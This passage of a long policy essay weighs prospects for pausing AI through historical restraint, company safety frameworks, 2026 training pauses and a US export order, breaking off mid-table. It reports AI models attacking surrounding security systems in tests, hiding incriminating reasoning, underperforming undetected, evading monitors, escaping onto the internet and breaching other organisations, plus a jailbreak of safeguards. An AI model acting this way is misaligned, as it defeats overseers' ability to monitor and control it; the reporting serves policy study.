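| Advice against the hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | None from this weapon | Small | Very large | Ordinary atomic bombs | Detection of tests, proposed | Rejected |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | Little known to the public | Small | Large in Soviet eyes | Nuclear weapons | None | Secretly broken for 17 years |

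The successes and failures differ more in how much the parties had to give up than in whether harm was already visible. Biologists and armies gave something up before harm was visible, while the destruction of Hiroshima did not lead to international control of the bomb. All three failures involved weapons that at least one great power thought it might need against another. The test ban lasted partly because it let the same powers keep developing their weapons underground.

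Visible harm seems to matter more when a restriction is burdensome but bearable. It helped persuade ozone negotiators to extend limits on chemicals from spray cans to refrigeration, and it gave Kennedy public support for a nuclear test ban treaty that his military disliked. If AI follows this pattern, governments could adopt light measures early, such as audits or a short waiting period, but a burdensome halt would require both a disaster and some assurance that rivals would stop too.

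The effect of verification is less clear. The bans on blinding lasers and biological weapons both lacked it, yet only the biological weapons ban is known to have suffered a large breach. The obvious explanation is that the Soviet government expected to gain more by cheating on that ban, though a secret stock of blinding lasers would also be hard to find, and the laser protocol permits one.

Eight cases can't firmly establish any of this, because they differ in many ways at once. The restrictions that required little sacrifice were also narrow, and the worst failures all occurred between two hostile superpowers. Nobody can tell from the table whether the hydrogen bomb went ahead because of its military value, because the Soviet Union was so closed, or because Truman consulted so few people. The eight are also famous cases, picked because they illustrate success or failure, so the number of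 successes among them doesn't show how often restraint works.

### Longer lists of restraint

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of law and technology, has collected far more examples. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he mentions radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, weather control and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. States undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and most ended without a bomb. Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because they hear much less about weapons that were never built than about frightening ones that were. When they do hear of an abandoned project, they tend to assume it could never have worked.

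It is just as easy to overcount restraint by including technologies that were delayed for other reasons. Maas later counted about 160 candidate cases and said that many needed much more investigation. Some cases on the published list have little to do with danger. Infighting delayed India's nuclear programme. English investors ignored mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a belief that petrol engines were more masculine, but the cars' batteries were also much worse. He says that only a few cases reflected real concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure.

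The list also doesn't show that restraint is likely, only that it is possible, because nobody has counted the technologies that went ahead. If 200 dangerous and tempting technologies had come up in all, 160 cases of restraint would mean that people resisted 80% of them. If 10,000 had, the share would be 1.6%.

The record of nuclear weapons programmes comes closest to a proper count of cases, and it shows that states sometimes forgo a very powerful weapon. However, many of those that stopped had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, or came under pressure from one. The United States and the Soviet Union, which led the race, never gave up their nuclear weapons, and an AI pause would require persuading those who lead in AI.

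AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others. This excludes projects that were simply bad investments. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming and asking around, then picked the promising ones, so their sample can't show how common such cases are.

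They have investigated three. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates what the world or particular countries lost by holding back:

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments it would need |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
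| Trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during Covid-19 | Ethics committees had more reason to fear harming volunteers than causing delay |

The estimates show that people will forgo enormous benefits, and in the case of geoengineering they have done so before any large-scale use. But the benefits would have been spread widely. Cooling the planet would help nearly everyone a little, so no single company loses trillions if it isn't done. The developer of a leading AI model collects much of the revenue itself, so it has far more reason to fight a restriction.

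The vaccine case suggests that fear of blame can also restrain a technology. People blame an ethics committee if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but hardly blame it if thousands die while it deliberates. An AI regulator with similar incentives might slow development for years without anyone voting for a pause, as one of Grace's critics feared.

*Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay by Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, treats the same history as reassuring. After 1978, the United States did not begin and complete another nuclear power plant until 2023, because regulators gradually made the plants uneconomical. The rest of the economy carried on, without the war or police state that someone in 1978 might have predicted on learning of such a long gap. Heninger therefore doubts Belrose's claim that stopping AI would take a global tyranny. He also doubts that a suppressed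 industry simply moves abroad, because clusters of innovation are hard to rebuild. He thinks preventing an invention is much easier than stopping its spread afterwards.

Heninger's evidence comes mostly from global pauses that lasted about 50 years, which would be more than enough for most AI proposals. One reader objected that his list leaves out the bans that failed, often on things people can make cheaply and in secret. Another thought AI would be harder to suppress than nuclear power because a company can train and sell a model within a year and might break even a few years later. Heninger answered that governments expected AI to be significant but not overwhelmingly valuable. That was a reasonable description of most governments in 2023, but it is much less convincing after Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI, wins".

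### Where the analogy with AI breaks

Maas found that countries and companies more often held back unilaterally when a technology needed many years of work, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing along the way. They also did so more often when a single institution controlled the technology or the public disliked it. Americans do distrust AI, but most of the other conditions are missing. Revenue from each new AI model can fund part of the next, while an unfinished mirror bacterium has no customers. Stopping frontier AI would also require several rival companies to stop building it, unlike the nuclear-powered aircraft, which the Pentagon could cancel by itself.

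Outsiders also have less financial control over AI development. Most biologists depend on grants, so a few agencies and foundations can discourage them from building a mirror cell before any law exists. The leading AI companies raise their money from investors and customers. This helps explain why Berg's letter worked and the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter did not. Berg and his co-signers worked in the field they wanted to restrict and could begin by stopping their own experiments, whereas most of those who signed the 2023 letter had no training run to stop.

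A limit on AI is also harder to define, because AI capabilities grow by degrees. It is fairly clear whether somebody has exploded a bomb in the atmosphere, and even the proposed limit on mirror life rests on a definite event, the creation of what the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) calls "replication-competent, self-sustaining" bacteria. The nearest equivalent for AI is a limit on computing power, which becomes less effective as algorithms improve.

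Existing models and narrow systems could do some of what a more capable general model would do. They might satisfy customers much as new refrigerants did when they replaced CFCs. But they would be a poor substitute for the next model if a military commander expects it to win a war or a company wants it to automate research.

Heninger points out that AI is easier to restrict in one respect, because the largest models need expensive, traceable hardware. Microbiologists can work with far less equipment. A mutual AI pause could therefore have better inspections than the Biological Weapons Convention has had, though how well monitoring would deter a secret project is a question for formal models.

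It is harder to judge from history how much time people would have after the first serious harm. The ozone layer deteriorated over decades and began to recover once emissions fell, so governments could act late and correct their mistakes. RAND thinks mirror life would allow no such second chance, because the first successful experiment might also make containment impossible. People who expect AI to resemble the ozone case can wait for measurable damage before acting. The attack on Hugging Face was survivable, but nobody can infer from it whether the next incident will be.

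## Whether companies kept their early promises when the triggers arrived

AI companies have made promises comparable to that of the biologists who stopped some of their experiments in 1974, but the biologists had little money at stake and the companies have far more to lose. The companies' safety policies are the main if-then commitments whose conditions have been met, so they offer some evidence of whether a promise to stop later would be kept. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work for days or weeks, but neither halted frontier development altogether.

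### What the companies promised

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. ARC Evals, the nonprofit that became METR, helped write it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. A model reached level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines or textbooks did, or if it showed early signs of autonomy. Anthropic then had to protect the model's weights from theft and block such misuse before releasing it. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, the company said, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly.

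OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which scored each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. In one worked example, which is close to what happened in 2026, staff forecast that a model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months, when its training finishes. The chief executive agrees, and training stops until safeguards bring the risk down to high. The framework called pausing "the last resort (but potentially necessary)".

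In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each promised to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies set their own thresholds, with no common judge or penalty, so the promise depends on each company's own policy. OpenAI's posts about its Astra model in August and September 2026 discuss its own framework and do not mention Seoul.

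In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* and kept only two thresholds, High and Critical. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The 2023 version required this for all software, so the new trigger was easier to reach. A model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

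The rule for release became less exact. OpenAI had required a score of medium or lower, but now it required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the standard for High models "super vague" and said nobody could tell how much assurance would be enough. OpenAI's safety advisers assess the safeguards, its leaders make the decision, and a committee of its board oversees them.

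The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic reached its level-3 trigger in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. It kept its promise by releasing the model with the level-3 safeguards, though about a week earlier it had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered attacks by the most sophisticated insiders. The company had spent months preparing the safeguards and did not have to stop training.

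The promise to stop training lasted until 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy replaced it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a roadmap of its safety work.

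Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also argued that tests often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, that governments had done little, and that no company could reach the highest levels of security without help.

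Transformer titled its article about the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of the policy, told Time that he found the change understandable but took it as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing the risks were falling behind the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that alarmed anyone.

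The new condition makes the limited-lead argument against unilateral pauses part of company policy. If two equally advanced companies both adopt the condition, neither has to stop, however dangerous their models become.

Anthropic rewrote its promise before declaring that any model required a pause, whereas in the theory of if-then commitments, a leading company breaks its promise after the trigger arrives. Rewriting it early was more honest than waiting, because leaving in place a promise the company did not intend to keep would have misled everyone who relied on it. A strict promise to pause may also tempt staff to decide that a model falls just short of the threshold. Still, the rewrite shows that such a policy does little to bind a company that can change it alone.

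### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's trigger arrived with less warning than in its 2023 example. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. The decisive tests were a few days old, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

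On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. In tests against a well-defended browser, Astra had found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI released the model two days later. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

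eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the public version refuses advanced cyber tasks such as writing proof-of-concept exploits. OpenAI reserved the strongest cyber features for a small group of testers. The 2023 framework had already mentioned restricting a model to trusted users as a possible safeguard, so OpenAI did not invent the restriction to excuse the release.

| The 2025 framework | What OpenAI did |
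|---|---|
| Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Stopped the work that missed its new controls, while some Astra training and tests continued |
| Protect a Critical model during development, whatever the plans for release | Isolated risky work, encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored it whenever it used tools |
| Release only if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Judged that they did, and restricted the strongest cyber features |
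| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Was still planning the update on 18 August |

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends mainly on the meaning of "until". On a lenient reading, the company could resume as soon as it had written down adequate controls, and OpenAI allowed only work that met them. The framework doesn't require it to publish a standard or have an outsider approve one. On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had agreed on a general standard for Critical models. Zvi had read the original framework this way in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, where he took Critical to mean that a company should not train the model further and should ideally go back to an earlier version.

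The stricter reading is closer to how most people would understand "halt further development". OpenAI slowed down and spent heavily on security, but it did not halt. The controls it described in August and September were specific, but outsiders could not compare them with a Critical standard fixed in advance. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in mid-August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's thresholds, so the company was revising its rules while applying them.

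OpenAI had evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had set traps to see whether a model given an almost impossible hacking task would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI relied on separate filters and monitoring to catch the 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse.

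OpenAI disclosed a weakness in the monitoring on release day. *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When researchers told Astra to underperform deliberately in tests, it could do so undetected. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. The 2025 framework requires a Critical model's safeguards to be robust to such abilities. OpenAI said that Astra had shown them mostly under instruction, that it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol, and that alignment was the main protection. But some of the evidence for better alignment comes from the model's behavior in tests, and these abilities could make that evidence less reliable.

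OpenAI did not use its escape clause. It justified the release by the quality of its safeguards, not by what a rival had done.

### The pauses of 2026

The table covers two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Companies now use RL to teach models to work as agents.

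| Company | Date | What stopped | How long | Cause | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | After the July breach of Hugging Face; announced 18 August | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The breach | Smaller-scale training under stricter controls |
| OpenAI | August | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The breach and concern about Astra's abilities | The run, under new security rules |
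| OpenAI | From 7 August | Work with Astra that missed new security controls | Varied | Astra's possible Critical level | Each project once it met the controls |
| Anthropic | Disclosed 31 August | Outside cyber evaluations and its riskier RL training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Security and alignment, after its models had breached other organisations | The environments |
| OpenAI | 20 September | RL training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model got onto the internet | Both, on 1 October, with training cut off from the internet |
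| OpenAI | Reported 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date given | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | No release reported |
| Anthropic | Announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Precaution over security and alignment | Not yet due; smaller-scale research continued |

Most of the August details come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but the 28 August restart of the largest run comes from *Path to Astra*. Anthropic described its halted evaluations in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) covered GPT-6.1. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the September incident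 to 2 September, but an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October would have begun on 20 September.

Anthropic also postponed some launches and delayed full internal use of an advanced model while it did more testing, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

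### How long the pauses lasted and what they covered

OpenAI's two completed pauses in RL training totaled 25 days, about a seventh of the six months that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, 11 days is about a tenth of the doubling time, and Anthropic's six-week delay is about a third. Anthropic's delay is therefore the most substantial, and Amodei may extend it if the safety work goes badly. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* reports that Amodei considers six weeks significant when a few months often separate the leading American companies.

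All of these pauses were partial. OpenAI kept selling its existing models throughout. It released Astra six days after restarting its largest RL run, while some of its smaller experiments were still paused. Anthropic delayed one stage of one model's training and kept doing smaller-scale research. A company can use a partial pause to prepare better experiments and cleaner data, so the delay to its next model may be shorter than the pause.

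Even so, the companies were willing to give up considerable time and resources for the pauses, without a law requiring it. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Anthropic reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others.

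The reasons OpenAI stopped are less encouraging for people who want companies to stop when a test gives a warning. OpenAI stopped RL training completely twice, both times after incidents in which its agents had escaped or gained access they should not have had. In response to the Critical finding alone, it stopped only the work that did not meet its new controls. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Sam Altman says the company had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety and alignment. But its agents attacked another company before it acted, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack for a week.

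Anthropic's six-week delay is the main exception. Amodei called it a precaution, and no particular breach caused it. It came nine months after Anthropic removed its promise to pause, so the company voluntarily did more than its policy appeared to require. This may be because managers find a delay easier to accept when they choose it and set its length.

An incident also gives a company a clear list of repairs. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that after the September escape, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before resuming. A pause until alignment is solved would have no such list, so a company would find it much harder to know when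 to end it.

Outsiders know about most of these pauses only because the companies announced them. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review in 2026, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. Three weeks after training resumed, the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

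### Whether rivals took advantage

Nothing in the record shows that a rival sped up because another company had paused. Rivals had little opportunity to do so, because OpenAI announced its two-week stop only after it had ended, and nobody can plan and complete a large training run in 11 days. The 2026 pauses are therefore weak evidence of what rivals would do during a six-month pause.

Rivals did not always join in, either. In mid-August, while OpenAI was holding back its largest run, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. By the end of the month it had disclosed its own partial halt, in response to its own incidents rather than to match OpenAI. Google kept releasing models in the autumn while Anthropic was postponing launches. Google had probably planned those releases long before, but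 customers could still move to whichever company had the newest model.

An older case better shows the effects of a longer delay. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. Claude came out in March 2023, four months after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and become the best-known company in the field. OpenAI broke no agreement to pause, but it still gained from Anthropic's restraint. Anthropic later recovered and went public, so the delay did not ruin it. That may be less reassuring in 2026, when AI advances much further in six months.

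### Holding companies to their own policies

California can now punish a company for breaking its published safety policy. Since January 2026, state law has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A month after the law took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. A violation could make OpenAI liable for millions of dollars, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

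The dispute was about safeguards against a model acting on its own, which the framework requires before OpenAI uses a High cyber model widely inside the company. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The framework mentions such autonomy when it explains the danger but not in its list of required safeguards, so the text partly supports each side. A court could settle questions like this, including what "halt further development" required OpenAI to do with Astra. But the fines also give companies a reason to write vaguer policies or to remove a promise before its trigger arrives.

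A federal law with its own thresholds would avoid that problem, and Amodei says he wants one. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, doubts that Anthropic will support one in practice. He noted in a post quoted by Common Dreams that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October, which would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to Amodei's proposals themselves, arguing that regulators don't know how to determine a model's future dangers, so official approval could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

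Bullock suggests that somebody write the strong bill Amodei's essay describes, and that Anthropic then state publicly whether it supports it.

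## How national security thinking changes the prospects for restraint

Courts and new laws are slow to hold an AI company to its promises. A government that treats AI as a threat to national security can act much faster. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models within hours. Whether this power makes a pause more likely depends on whether officials fear that a rival will get the technology or that nobody will be able to control it.

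### How an issue becomes a security matter

Political scientists use the term "securitization" for the process by which people come to treat an issue as a matter of survival. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out the theory and leaves aside whether the threat is real.

Securitization begins when somebody with authority, usually a political leader or senior official, declares that something valuable faces a threat to its existence. The thing threatened is often the state, but it can also be a nation's identity or the environment. An audience then has to accept the claim. Depending on the country and the measure, the audience may be voters, legislators, generals or allied governments. If enough of them accept it, the leader can do things that would normally break the rules, such as acting in secret or skipping the usual votes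 and hearings. Without that acceptance, the declaration is only a "securitizing move".

Buzan and his co-authors mostly saw securitization as a failure of ordinary politics and preferred to return issues to open debate. Later scholars pointed out that officials can also securitize an issue through routine decisions about licences and surveillance, without any dramatic declaration.

Treating a technology as a national security issue can lead a government to restrain it or to pursue it, depending on what officials see as the threat. Officials who want to protect their country from a rival will deny the technology to the rival and try to get more of it themselves. If they want to protect everyone from the technology, they have to limit their own side too.

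### From chips to models

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Few people had to be convinced, and voters played little part. Congress already distrusted China, and the Dutch and Japanese governments, whose companies make much of the equipment, announced similar controls in 2023.

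In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended export controls to the weights of the most advanced models, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. Trump treated the chip controls partly as something to bargain with. His administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again in July. It was still revising the chip rules in November 2026. Officials have presented the controls as a way to stay ahead.

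National security also became an argument against regulating AI at home. At the 2025 AI summit in Paris, Vice President Vance warned that "hostile foreign adversaries" were turning AI into a weapon. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that policymakers who equate AI leadership with national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Companies use the argument too. In 2025, Amazon told the government that policies favouring "technological dynamism and open markets" would best serve the country's security.

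In China, Communist Party leaders declare security threats, and they need officials and companies to act more than they need voters to agree. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares American, European and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025 and describes a Chinese approach that ties AI security to social stability, information control and technological self-reliance. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. In 2025, the American and Chinese governments both treated Nvidia's H20 chip as a danger within four months. After Washington reopened sales of the chip in July, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in it and later discouraged companies from buying it.

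In both countries, then, security policy has mostly accompanied faster development. There is some basis for a different policy. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), which collected statements by policymakers and the technical experts who inform them, found that experts in both countries seemed to share an understanding of some concrete safety problems. But many of these experts only advise the people in power.

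### The first models that could hack

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself. The company considered it too dangerous for wide release and gave access to about 40 organisations. One was the National Security Agency, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had blacklisted Anthropic. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* attributes that dispute to the company's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

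Washington's early response to a dangerous model, Anthropic's Mythos, was to use it and to limit who else could. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the administration soon wanted more access for itself. But when Anthropic proposed giving access to about 70 more companies, the White House objected. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, officials cited security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power. A shortage could have affected the government's own use, but Anthropic denied that there was a shortage. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* noted that the White House was also considering an order to bring Anthropic back into federal use.

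### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then got around Fable's safeguards. They prompted it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

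After the report reached the government, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

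According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks said Amazon's technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

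The government used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect without public consultation. The Commerce Department had already used such letters to block chip sales to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds: the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a Commerce regulation covering goods that foreign military intelligence might obtain.

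Both grounds were open to challenge. The regulation covers particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Commerce had issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software generally does not, and the House had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law. The government could argue that foreigners with access could copy a model through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the rules do not treat the release of ordinary software to a foreigner in the United States as an export of its source code, even though a skilled person can reverse-engineer that code. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. A customer with employees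 in Canada sued on 23 June.

The order was quick partly because few people had to approve it. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told Congress in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one. The procedure would count as exceptional in Buzan et al.'s sense, although it used an existing licensing power.

On 26 June the government let selected American organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. It withdrew the whole order on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. The administration had its own reason to settle.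 Rozenshtein pointed out that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he did not define what would count as either.

### Two readings of the order

The order may encourage people who want a pause. An administration that opposed AI regulation stopped one of the world's richest AI companies from selling its best product, without a new law or proof of serious harm. The company obeyed the same evening. Other developers seem to have noticed, because OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to partners whose names it had shared with the government. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

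But limiting dissemination is different from limiting AI. The letter did not mention training, and it left Americans free to use both models. They lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from other users. The government also brought back Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, before Fable. That order makes sense if officials were worried about hostile users, since vetted American organisations were unlikely to misuse the model, but it makes little sense if they feared the model itself. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, whereas AI researchers usually use that word for making a system do what people intend.

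Some people saw the order as part of the administration's feud with Anthropic. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to put the same controls on other models with similar abilities. The request to OpenAI is some evidence against this explanation.

On balance, the terms of the order fit the second reading better. The order shows that the government can act against a company quickly, but not that officials would use this power to hold back their own side. Export law is also poorly suited to a pause, because it would not stop an American company from training a model at home with American staff, though losing its foreign researchers would slow it down. Anthropic and Rozenshtein both want Congress to write a law with clear standards for blocking a model, and such a law could also cover domestic dangers.

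The attack on Hugging Face a month later led to a different proposal. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) also invokes national security, but the danger it describes comes from American models that escape their developers' control. Lieu's bill would let officials shut a system down for everyone.

| Measure | Who declared the threat | What they wanted to protect | Who had to accept it | What followed |
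|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, from 2022 | The White House | The American lead over China | Congress and allied governments | Licences for chips and equipment |
| Chinese AI rules, from 2023 | Party leaders | Social stability and self-reliance | Officials and companies | Security assessments, pressure to buy Chinese chips |
| The June 2026 order | The Commerce Department | Computer networks that foreigners might attack | Mainly Anthropic | A private letter with immediate effect |
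| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Members of Congress | The public, from AI that escapes control | Congress and the president | No law by early December |

### When evidence of danger is also evidence of value

A model that can break into a well-defended network is dangerous, and intelligence agencies will want it for the same reason. A single demonstration of this ability can therefore increase both support for a pause and the temptation to defect from it.

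A rough calculation with invented figures shows why the type of evidence matters. Suppose a government would gain 100 from a powerful system it controlled and lose 200 if the system escaped control. Officials who see a 90% chance of keeping control expect to gain 70 by building it (90 minus 20). If a test then shows that the system is twice as powerful as they thought, doubling both the gain and the loss, they expect to gain 140. If the test instead lowers their confidence in control to 60%, they expect to lose 20 (60 minus 80) and would rather nobody built it. They expect a loss whenever they put the chance of keeping control below two in three.

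In this example, evidence that the system is more powerful is never enough by itself to turn a willing government against building it. It could be if the possible loss grew faster than the gain, as it might once an escape could kill everyone. The same evidence can also widen disagreements between officials. When the power doubles, the official with 90% confidence expects to gain twice as much, while a colleague with 60% confidence expects to lose 40 instead of 20.

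Doubts about whether AI can be controlled are a reason to want both sides to stop. They do not justify stopping alone if a rival would build the system anyway, because an AI that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would endanger Americans too. Fear of the rival, however, makes a government want to carry on even when it distrusts the technology, as it did when President Truman decided to build the hydrogen bomb.

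The table applies this reasoning to different kinds of evidence. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

| What people learn | Support for a pause | Temptation to defect |
|---|---|---|
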